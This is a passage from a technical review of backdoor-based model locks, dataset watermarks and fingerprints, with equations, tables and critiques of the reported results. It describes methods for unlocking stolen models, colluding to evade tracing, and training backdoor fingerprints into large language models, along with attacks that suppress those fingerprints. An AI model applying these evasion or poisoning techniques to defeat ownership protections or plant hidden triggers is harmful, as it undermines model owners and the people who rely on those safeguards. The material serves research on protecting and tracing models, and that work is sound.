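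Yang and colleagues examined this threat in more detail in *Authority Backdoor*. Their trigger is a fixed pattern of 3 by 3 pixels derived from the authorised user's chip. The secret is therefore not in the stolen model file, but anyone who sees one marked picture could copy the pattern onto others. Training minimises

L = (1/N)·[Σ CE(f(x), y) + λ·Σ CE(f(x), r)]

The first sum covers marked pictures with their true labels y, and the second covers clean pictures with random wrong labels r. N is the number of pictures in the batch, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. A larger λ puts more weight on making the model useless without the trigger.

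On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 6.02% without the key. Neural Cleanse found a pattern that raised it only to 31.10%, because this lock has no single target class. Yang and colleagues then searched for a pattern that gave pictures their correct labels. The pattern they found defeated the lock, raising accuracy to 94.26%, slightly above the 94.13% achieved with the genuine key.

### Randomised smoothing

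To counter this attack, Yang and colleagues turned to *randomised smoothing*. The owner trains the classifier on pictures with random Gaussian noise of strength σ. To classify a picture, the program makes many noisy copies, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer under the noise is at least p, no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

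can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal distribution stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.9 and p = 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so R is about 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 to each of 81 values would reach this limit. At p = 50%, R is zero.

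The paper's introduction reports that the attack then reached only 9.25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.47% for clean pictures. The main results give 14.18% and 14.34%. Either way, the attacker gained nothing, but customers lost a lot of accuracy. These are the main results for ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Genuine key, original lock | Attacker's trigger, original lock | Genuine key, smoothed | Attacker's trigger, smoothed | No trigger, smoothed |
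|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.18% | 14.34% |
| Traffic signs | 98.55% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.24% | 14.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.03% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.86% | 12.18% |

Yang and colleagues' claim that authorised users lose only a modest amount of accuracy is hard to accept for the last two datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, smoothing lowered authorised users' accuracy by 34.5 points and the attacker's by 1.2.

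The formula guarantees that a clean picture with a wrong answer keeps that answer under any trigger smaller than R. But the key also changes the picture, and it has to change the answer. For every picture the key unlocks, R can therefore be no larger than the key's change, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can make changes that large. For example, changing each of the 27 values in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours by 0.5 gives a total size of 2.6.

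Yang and colleagues report no values of R and do not show that the attacker's triggers were small enough to be covered by the guarantee, so the good results in the table are experimental evidence about one attack. It is also unclear whether they repeated the search on the smoothed model or reused a trigger found on the original one, which would be a much easier test to pass. The guarantee covers only changes to the picture, not changes a thief makes to the weights.

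### Retraining a stolen model

A locked model, unlike one with a malicious backdoor, misclassifies nearly all clean pictures, so every correctly labelled picture should produce a large correction during fine-tuning. A thief with labelled data therefore has an advantage over a defender repairing a backdoored model.

Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning with only 100 clean pictures and ten passes. Accuracy without the key went from 0.55% to 0.15%, so the model stayed locked, but a thief might have thousands of pictures. For this test, they had also trained the model to avoid correct answers on clean pictures. This pushed accuracy far below chance, so the class with the lowest score may be the right answer.

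They also say that SecureNet, a 2024 lock that combines a digital key with backdoor training, is vulnerable to fine-tuning and adaptive attacks. *IDEA* criticises SecureNet and SSAT, among other locks, for leaving the early layers almost unchanged. Neither paper reports a fine-tuning test of SecureNet, and both propose competing locks. The claims about SSAT conflict, since Xue and colleagues list fine-tuning among the attacks it withstands.

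IDEA tries to make the early layers useless to a thief as well. The owner builds a separate model for each customer:

1. A "real expert" learns to classify pictures that carry the customer's key, a string of bits hidden by an encoder.
2. Two "fake experts" handle clean pictures and pictures with a wrong key. Their training minimises the information that their features share with the real expert's at four depths in the network.
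3. A new network learns to imitate all three experts, both in its answers and at those four depths. The customer receives only this network, the encoder and the key.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 protected this way was 93.15% accurate with the right key, 10.13% on clean pictures and 9.69% with a wrong key. The unprotected model scored 93.58%.

The IDEA paper then reports fine-tuning protected models for 100 passes on 5–20% of the training data. Even with 20%, accuracy on clean pictures remained well below that of the unprotected model. A simpler version of IDEA, trained to imitate only the experts' final answers, was easier to unlock. This supports the argument for protecting early layers, although the comparison was with that simpler version, not with SecureNet or SSAT.

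A thief's real gain from retraining is the extra accuracy over a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. *IDEA* does not report that baseline. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned ActiveDaemon's models only on other datasets, so their test doesn't measure this gain either. Experiments that reused a model for a new task by retraining only its last layer provide some indirect evidence. A CIFAR-10 model adapted to Caltech-101, which has 101 kinds of object, reached 68.17% accuracy if unprotected and 54.62% if protected. For a traffic-sign model adapted to CIFAR-10, the figures were 50.85% and 22.80%. The first result suggests that a thief can still get considerable use out of the protected models' features, although *IDEA* calls them meaningless.

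The thief can also leave the weights alone and train an imitation of the encoder. With up to 5,000 clean pictures, the best imitation restored accuracy to 22.13%. Intercepted pairs of clean and marked pictures helped much more, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.06% with 3,000 pairs to 56.84% with 5,000. *IDEA* treats this as evidence of resilience because so many pairs would be hard to collect. But accuracy was still rising steeply at the largest number tested, and anyone who has the encoder and key can make as many pairs as they like.

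### An authorised user's encoder

In their survey, Xue and colleagues argue that cracking the 2022 scheme's encoder would be harder than stealing a commercial model, because the encoder's training involved the classifier and four loss functions and because it contains a unique user fingerprint. They report no test of this claim. A thief also wouldn't need to understand the encoder, because copying the customer's file would be enough.

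Results for ActiveDaemon suggest that a thief may not need that file. Ren and colleagues found that an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 could unlock a model trained on ImageNet with 74.28% accuracy, about one percentage point below the result with an encoder trained on ImageNet. They present this as convenient for customers, who can use one encoder for several kinds of picture. But if independently trained encoders are interchangeable, an outsider with a stolen classifier could train one using the published code and public pictures. Ren and colleagues do not say how independent the two encoders were, so this needs a direct test. The owner's decoder could reject the outsider's pictures only if they went through the owner's server.

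IDEA requires a particular key, so the encoder alone does not unlock a model. On small-image datasets, one wrong bit in a 256-bit key severely reduced accuracy, and three wrong bits left it at 21% or less. On ten ImageNet classes, with a 1,024-bit key, one wrong bit lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, and 13 lowered it by more than 40. Guessing the whole key at random is still hopeless. But because accuracy falls gradually, a thief who already knew most of the key could try changing one bit at a time and keep the changes that raised accuracy. The separation between encoder and key is also somewhat artificial, since the customer receives both and may store them together.

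It would be even simpler for a dishonest customer to label a large set of pictures with the unlocked model and train an ordinary classifier on those labels. None of these studies tests this. Ren and colleagues' extraction attack used no tokens, but with valid tokens ActiveDaemon is almost as accurate as an unprotected model. The new classifier should therefore come close to the 89.16% they measured for the unprotected CIFAR-10 model, and it would have no lock.

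### Several users' encoders

According to the survey, customers might collude by building an equivalent model together or by selling access to outsiders. The survey reports no experiment on either for the sample-specific scheme.

Colluders could also try to hide who marked a picture. Suppose Alice and Bob each mark the same picture with their own random 100-bit string, then average the results. The two strings agree on about 50 bits, which the decoder might still read correctly. If its output for the other 50 is random, the decoded string will match each of theirs on about 75 bits. A threshold of 90 matching bits would miss both colluders, while a threshold of 70 would usually catch both but would also match about 40 in a million innocent customers by chance. It is unclear whether a classifier would accept two half-strength marks, since ActiveDaemon's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 24%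 when a token lost 40% of its pixels.

Schemes that give each customer a different model make sharing easier to trace. In a test of IDEA with ten models and ten keys, no model was more than 20% accurate with another customer's key. The owner can therefore try every recorded key on a suspect copy to see which one unlocks it. Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users and gave each a different set of expected answers to the same test pictures. Each user's copy matched its own set perfectly, and on CIFAR-10 it never matched more than 23% of anyone else's. Both tests assume that each leaked copy comes from one customer and still has its lock or signature check. They don't cover customers who compare their copies to remove the protection.

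## Tracing datasets, model copies and poisoned data (2018–2026)

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to help a model's owner prove theft. They took 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task, gave each one a random class label, such as "automobile", and added two of them to every batch of ordinary training images. An independently trained classifier is unlikely to give most of these images the same labels, so a suspect model that does so is very probably a copy.

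| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked model | Accuracy, marked model | Secret answers, unmarked model | Secret answers, marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The mark survived heavy fine-tuning if the classifier had learned the secret images from the start of training. Classifiers that learned them only after ordinary training forgot many of the answers when fine-tuned, especially on CIFAR-100. A second mark that a thief adds to a stolen model has the same weakness. When Adi and colleagues added one and then fine-tuned the model, the new mark faded and the original remained.

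Retraining for a different task erased more of the secret answers. An ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 still gave 24% of them, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But for this test, the researchers put back the model's original output layer, which an owner who can only send queries could not do.

A dishonest person could run any 100 images through someone else's model, record the answers and claim they are a secret mark. To rule this out, the owner publishes *commitments* before any dispute. These sealed records hide the images and labels but prevent the owner from changing them later. If the owner opens the records in court, anyone who sees the images can train the mark away, so Adi and colleagues also outline a protocol in which the owner proves that the mark is present without revealing it.

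### Testing whether a model learned from a dataset

The owner of a dataset does not control how other people train on it, so the mark has to work through the data alone. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) used BadNets and Blended triggers as the mark. The owner marks a few samples before publishing the dataset. To test a suspect model later, the owner compares its outputs on clean images with its outputs on marked copies of the same images.

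False labels make a dataset less useful and are easy to notice. In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) kept the correct labels and marked about 1% of the samples, all from the target class. To make the classifier learn the trigger despite the correct labels, they first added adversarial noise that weakened the image's ordinary features, then added a coloured patch or a faint mosaic. The same approach works for text and sound. For text, they substituted synonyms or inserted words until a classifier misclassified the passage, then added a trigger word or rewrote the passage in an unusual style. For speech, the trigger was a pulse lasting 1% of the recording.

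To decide whether a model has learned the mark, the owner can use a *paired t-test*. In this invented example, the target class is "aeroplane" and the numbers are the probabilities that the suspect model gives it:

| Picture | Clean | Marked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Bird | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Dog | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

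The average rise d is 0.72 and the standard deviation s is 0.107. The owner also sets a margin τ, here 0.25, because a small rise could have an innocent cause. With n pictures, the test statistic is

t = (d − τ) / (s / √n) = (0.72 − 0.25) / (0.107 / √5) ≈ 9.8

If the true average rise were only 0.25, a value this high would occur about three times in 10,000, so p is about 0.0003. The usual rule is to accept the accusation if p is below 0.05. If the measured average rise were 0.01, t would be negative and the test would not support the owner's accusation.

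The p-value accounts for luck in the choice of pictures, but not for the possibility that models which never saw the dataset also respond to the mark. The owner can only find that out by testing such models.

### X-Mark and marks computed for each sample

A thief who discovers a fixed mark in one sample can search the dataset for it and delete every sample that carries it. Sample-specific marks have no common pattern to search for, although a detector such as Beatrix might still expose them. However, they are harder for classifiers to learn, as the BAAT study showed. The owner also has to keep the generator, and keep it secret, to test a suspect model.

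Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, designed a sample-specific mark with correct labels for chest X-rays. These scans are often larger than 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, but developers shrink them before training, which can erase a faint mark. The scheme works as follows:

1. The owner trains an ordinary classifier, the surrogate, on the clean scans.
2. The owner trains a U-Net generator to change each scan by at most 16 brightness levels. The generator also receives a map of the regions that most influence the surrogate, which keeps the changes mainly within the chest.
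3. The owner marks some scans that show no disease and correctly carry the label "No Finding", then publishes the dataset.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner marks scans that do show disease and checks whether the probability of "No Finding" rises.

The generator's training minimises

L = L_t + L_nt + 10·L_LPIPS + 3·L_Lap

- L_t is low when the surrogate no longer recognises a marked scan without disease as "No Finding". This hides the ordinary evidence for the label, so a new classifier has to learn the mark instead.
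- L_nt is low when the surrogate labels a marked scan with disease "No Finding".
- L_LPIPS measures the visible difference between the clean and marked scans.
- L_Lap compares the two scans at three levels of detail and penalises sharp, fine changes, which would disappear when someone shrinks the scan.

The experiments used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. A classifier trained on the marked data labelled every marked test scan showing disease as "No Finding". Its accuracy on unmarked scans was 84.88%, compared with 81.89% for a classifier trained on unmarked data. WaNet's warp mostly failed to survive the shrinking and succeeded only 16.81% of the time.

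Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the ownership test with 100 scans and a margin of 0.25. They compared X-Mark with SSCL-BW, a sample-specific mark from October 2025 that also keeps the correct labels and was the starting point for their design:

| Suspect model and mark | Rise, SSCL-BW | p, SSCL-BW | Rise, X-Mark | p, X-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the marked data, right mark | 0.87 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.84 | 10⁻⁵³ |
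| Trained on the marked data, different mark | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Never trained on the marked data | 0.29 | 0.058 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The last row is a serious weakness. An innocent model responded to both marks, and both average rises were above the margin. The test cleared the model only because 100 scans were too few to be sure that the rise exceeded 0.25. If the average and spread stayed the same, about 110 scans would be enough to convict the innocent model under SSCL-BW, and about 5,000 under X-Mark. (The abstract says that X-Mark reduces the probability of false positives by 12%, but 12% is the reduction in the average rise.)

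Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the marks resemble features that any chest X-ray classifier learns. A more direct explanation is that L_nt trains the generator to fool a classifier that has never seen the mark. The generator therefore produces adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. The gap between 0.26 and 0.84 is wide enough for a much higher margin, such as 0.5. The owner should choose the margin after testing many independently trained innocent models, because a single one gives little idea of how much they vary.

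X-Mark kept its full success rate on four classifier architectures and when developers shrank the scans to 128 by 128 pixels, but it weakened at 64 by 64 and below. Fine-tuning for 100 passes had almost no effect, but it changed only the final, fully connected layers, whereas repairs such as FST and FT-SAM change the whole network. Pruning did not reduce the success rate, even when it removed nearly all the neurons in the last convolutional layer and lowered clean accuracy. This robustness is not purely an advantage, because a mark may be hard to remove precisely because it also works on clean models.

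### Do these marks harm honest users?

A dataset mark puts a backdoor in every model trained on the data, including models trained with permission. Anyone who obtains the trigger can make those models output the target class. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with marks that have no target class. In the simpler version, the owner marks some images and labels each at random from all the classes. A model trained on them should classify marked images unpredictably.

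They measure this unpredictability with

D = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N)·H(Pⱼ)

Here Nⱼ is the number of test images whose true class is j, N is the total number of test images, Pⱼ is the distribution of the model's predictions for marked images from class j, and H is entropy. If the model classifies every marked ship as an aeroplane, the entropy for ships is zero. If its predictions for marked ships are spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum. A higher D means someone with the trigger has less control over the model's prediction.

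A careful user might notice that the random labels are false. In a second version, the owner keeps the correct labels and trains a generator to choose the changes to the images. Training alternates between fitting a classifier to the marked dataset and adjusting the generator so that this classifier makes more errors on marked images and spreads its probability over more classes. Li and colleagues describe this version as stealthier but less effective. In both versions, the owner tests whether the probability of the *correct* class falls by more than a set margin.

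Removing the target class reduces the danger but does not make the mark "harmless", the word used in the paper's title. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care which other sign the classifier reports. Untargeted marks also work poorly for some tasks. In Kulkarni and colleagues' X-ray experiments, where a scan can have several labels, the random-label version succeeded only 22.45% of the time.

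*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) traces a dataset without a backdoor. It selects the images that are hardest for a stand-in classifier and changes them slightly to make them harder still. The owner puts these images in the dataset and later sends them to a suspect model. A model usually has a lower loss on images it has trained on, and the difference is greatest for hard ones. Suppose a model that has never seen a hard image gives its correct label a probability of 5%, while one that trained on it gives 90%. The losses are 3.0 and 0.1. For an easy image, the probabilities might be 95% and 99%, and the losses would differ by only 0.04.

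Zhu and colleagues report accurate detection on four image collections, including medical and satellite pictures, with little effect on the models' performance. Their method has no trigger for an attacker to steal, but the evidence depends on a few particular images and disappears if the thief happens to leave them out of training. An owner with a backdoor mark can instead run the test on any new picture.

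### Marks in data without labels

Self-supervised encoders, like those that DSBA attacks, learn without labels. One way to train them is *contrastive learning*, in which the program takes two random crops of a picture and adjusts the encoder to give them similar features. A dataset owner has no labels to falsify and does not know which classes the encoder's users will later need. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested whether six existing poisoning attacks could still serve as marks.

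They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, chose "truck" as the target class, and trained encoders with four contrastive methods. Two attacks, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, did no better than chance. Both assume that the target class is absent from the original training data, and real trucks in the dataset interfered with the association they try to create. The other four gave mixed results:

| Mark | How it changes the image | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Structural similarity to original, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 |
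|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Adds a small patch | 13–39% | Near chance | 0.88 and 0.99 |
| CTRL | Alters colour frequencies | 10–98% | Near chance | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| BLTO | Uses a trained generator | 91–93% | About 10 points lower | 0.95 and 0.83 |
| NA | Joins a patched picture to one of the target class | Over 88% | 85–100% | 0.12 and 0.22 |

A weak attack can still be a usable mark, because the owner only needs to detect a change in the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues send the suspect model clean pictures from many classes and calculate S, the average similarity between its outputs, then repeat this with marked copies of the pictures to get S′. If the mark moves the outputs for different pictures towards one region of the output space, the difference Δ = S′ − S should be large. SSL-Backdoor, despite its low success rate, produced a Δ of 0.16 in the features of one CIFAR-10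 encoder, compared with at most 0.04 in three backdoor-free encoders trained by the same method.

Image size was a major obstacle. Neither SSL-Backdoor nor CTRL left a detectable mark on ImageNet100, whose images are 224 pixels wide, compared with 32 in CIFAR-10. SSL-Backdoor's patch covers a much smaller share of these larger images. CTRL also failed on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, one of the four training methods. The owner cannot choose the thief's training method, so a mark that depends on that method is unreliable.

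BLTO comes closest to the sample-specific attacks, since its generator takes the picture as input. Dai and colleagues recommend it for its balance of detection and image quality, and suggest a threshold for Δ of 0.10 to 0.12 on ImageNet100 when the owner can see the encoder's features. This is risky because, in their own results, three of the 12 innocent encoders had an average Δ above 0.10, and the highest, at 0.119, exceeded the 0.110 of one encoder trained on the marked data. No threshold on average Δ can therefore separate the two groups. NA separates them, but its joined pictures are so conspicuous that a thief could easily delete them.

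The test also becomes weaker when users see less of the model's output. If they see only the final label, BLTO's mark is undetectable on ImageNet100, and NA's signal nearly vanishes. Fine-tuning is less of a problem for BLTO. When Dai and colleagues adapted marked CIFAR-10 encoders to two other datasets, BLTO's Δ rose. With one training method, it went from 0.17 to at least 0.30, while CTRL's fell from 0.31 to about 0.11.

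### A different mark for each buyer

A mark shared by every copy of a model shows who made it but not who leaked it. In a 2022 scheme by Wang, Xu and colleagues, described in the survey by Xue and colleagues, the seller uses falsely labelled training data to plant a different backdoor in each buyer's copy. Each backdoor has its own set of test images, so the seller can trace a copy found online by checking which set activates a backdoor. Ngo and colleagues trace leaked copies in a similar way. *IDEA* reports that the owner can also read a customer's key from submitted queries with almost 100% accuracy.

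Buyers can try to defeat these marks by comparing copies. If Alice's and Bob's copies carry different backdoors, the copies' outputs will differ on the seller's test images and match on most ordinary ones. Alice and Bob could therefore run both copies on every query and refuse to answer whenever the outputs differ. A dishonest seller could also leak a copy and blame the buyer.

Language models can hold far more marks. Their *fingerprints* are secret prompts, called keys, each paired with a response that the owner trains the model to give. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, without a significant loss of performance, whereas earlier methods that used natural-looking keys began to damage the model after a few hundred. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 pairs, more than 60%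 survived fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

With so many pairs, the owner can give each one to a random selection of buyers. Any small group of colluders will share some pairs, which they cannot find by comparing their copies. In one experiment with 2,048 copies, each pair had a 24.3% chance of going into any given copy. With 2,048 pairs, a copy holds about 500, and three colluders share about 29. With more than 2,048 pairs, Nasery and colleagues could almost always identify at least one of the three.

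This defence assumes that the colluders combine copies from the same owner. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, combined a fingerprinted model with two different language models and tested two ways of merging their outputs. One suppressed every fingerprint response for all three fingerprinting methods tested, and the other suppressed 78–100% on average, depending on the method. Both largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks. Nasery and colleagues' scheme was not among the three. Its unusual but plausible responses may be harder to filter out, but its collusion defence relies on pairs that the combined models share, and unrelated models would share none.

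### Finding the poisoned samples behind an attack

After a backdoored classifier fails on a suspicious image, an investigator wants to know which training samples caused the failure. If the trigger were a BadNets square, the investigator could cut it out of the image and search the training set for it. This would not work for a sample-specific trigger, even if the investigator recovered it exactly, because no training image contains the same trigger.

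*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces an attack to the poisoned training samples without matching triggers. It groups the training samples by their effect on the model's weights, then uses an unlearning method to find and discard groups that the observed attack does not depend on. Repeating this on the rest should leave only the samples responsible for the attack. In principle, this could work for sample-specific triggers, since images with different residuals can still push the weights in a similar direction. ISSBA would be an easy case, because its false labels already reveal the poisoned images. DSA, which needs fewer poisoned images, and BAAT, which keeps the correct labels, would be harder tests.

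To identify the attacker, an investigator needs both the poisoned samples and a record of who supplied each one. Images collected from the open web often have no reliable record of this.
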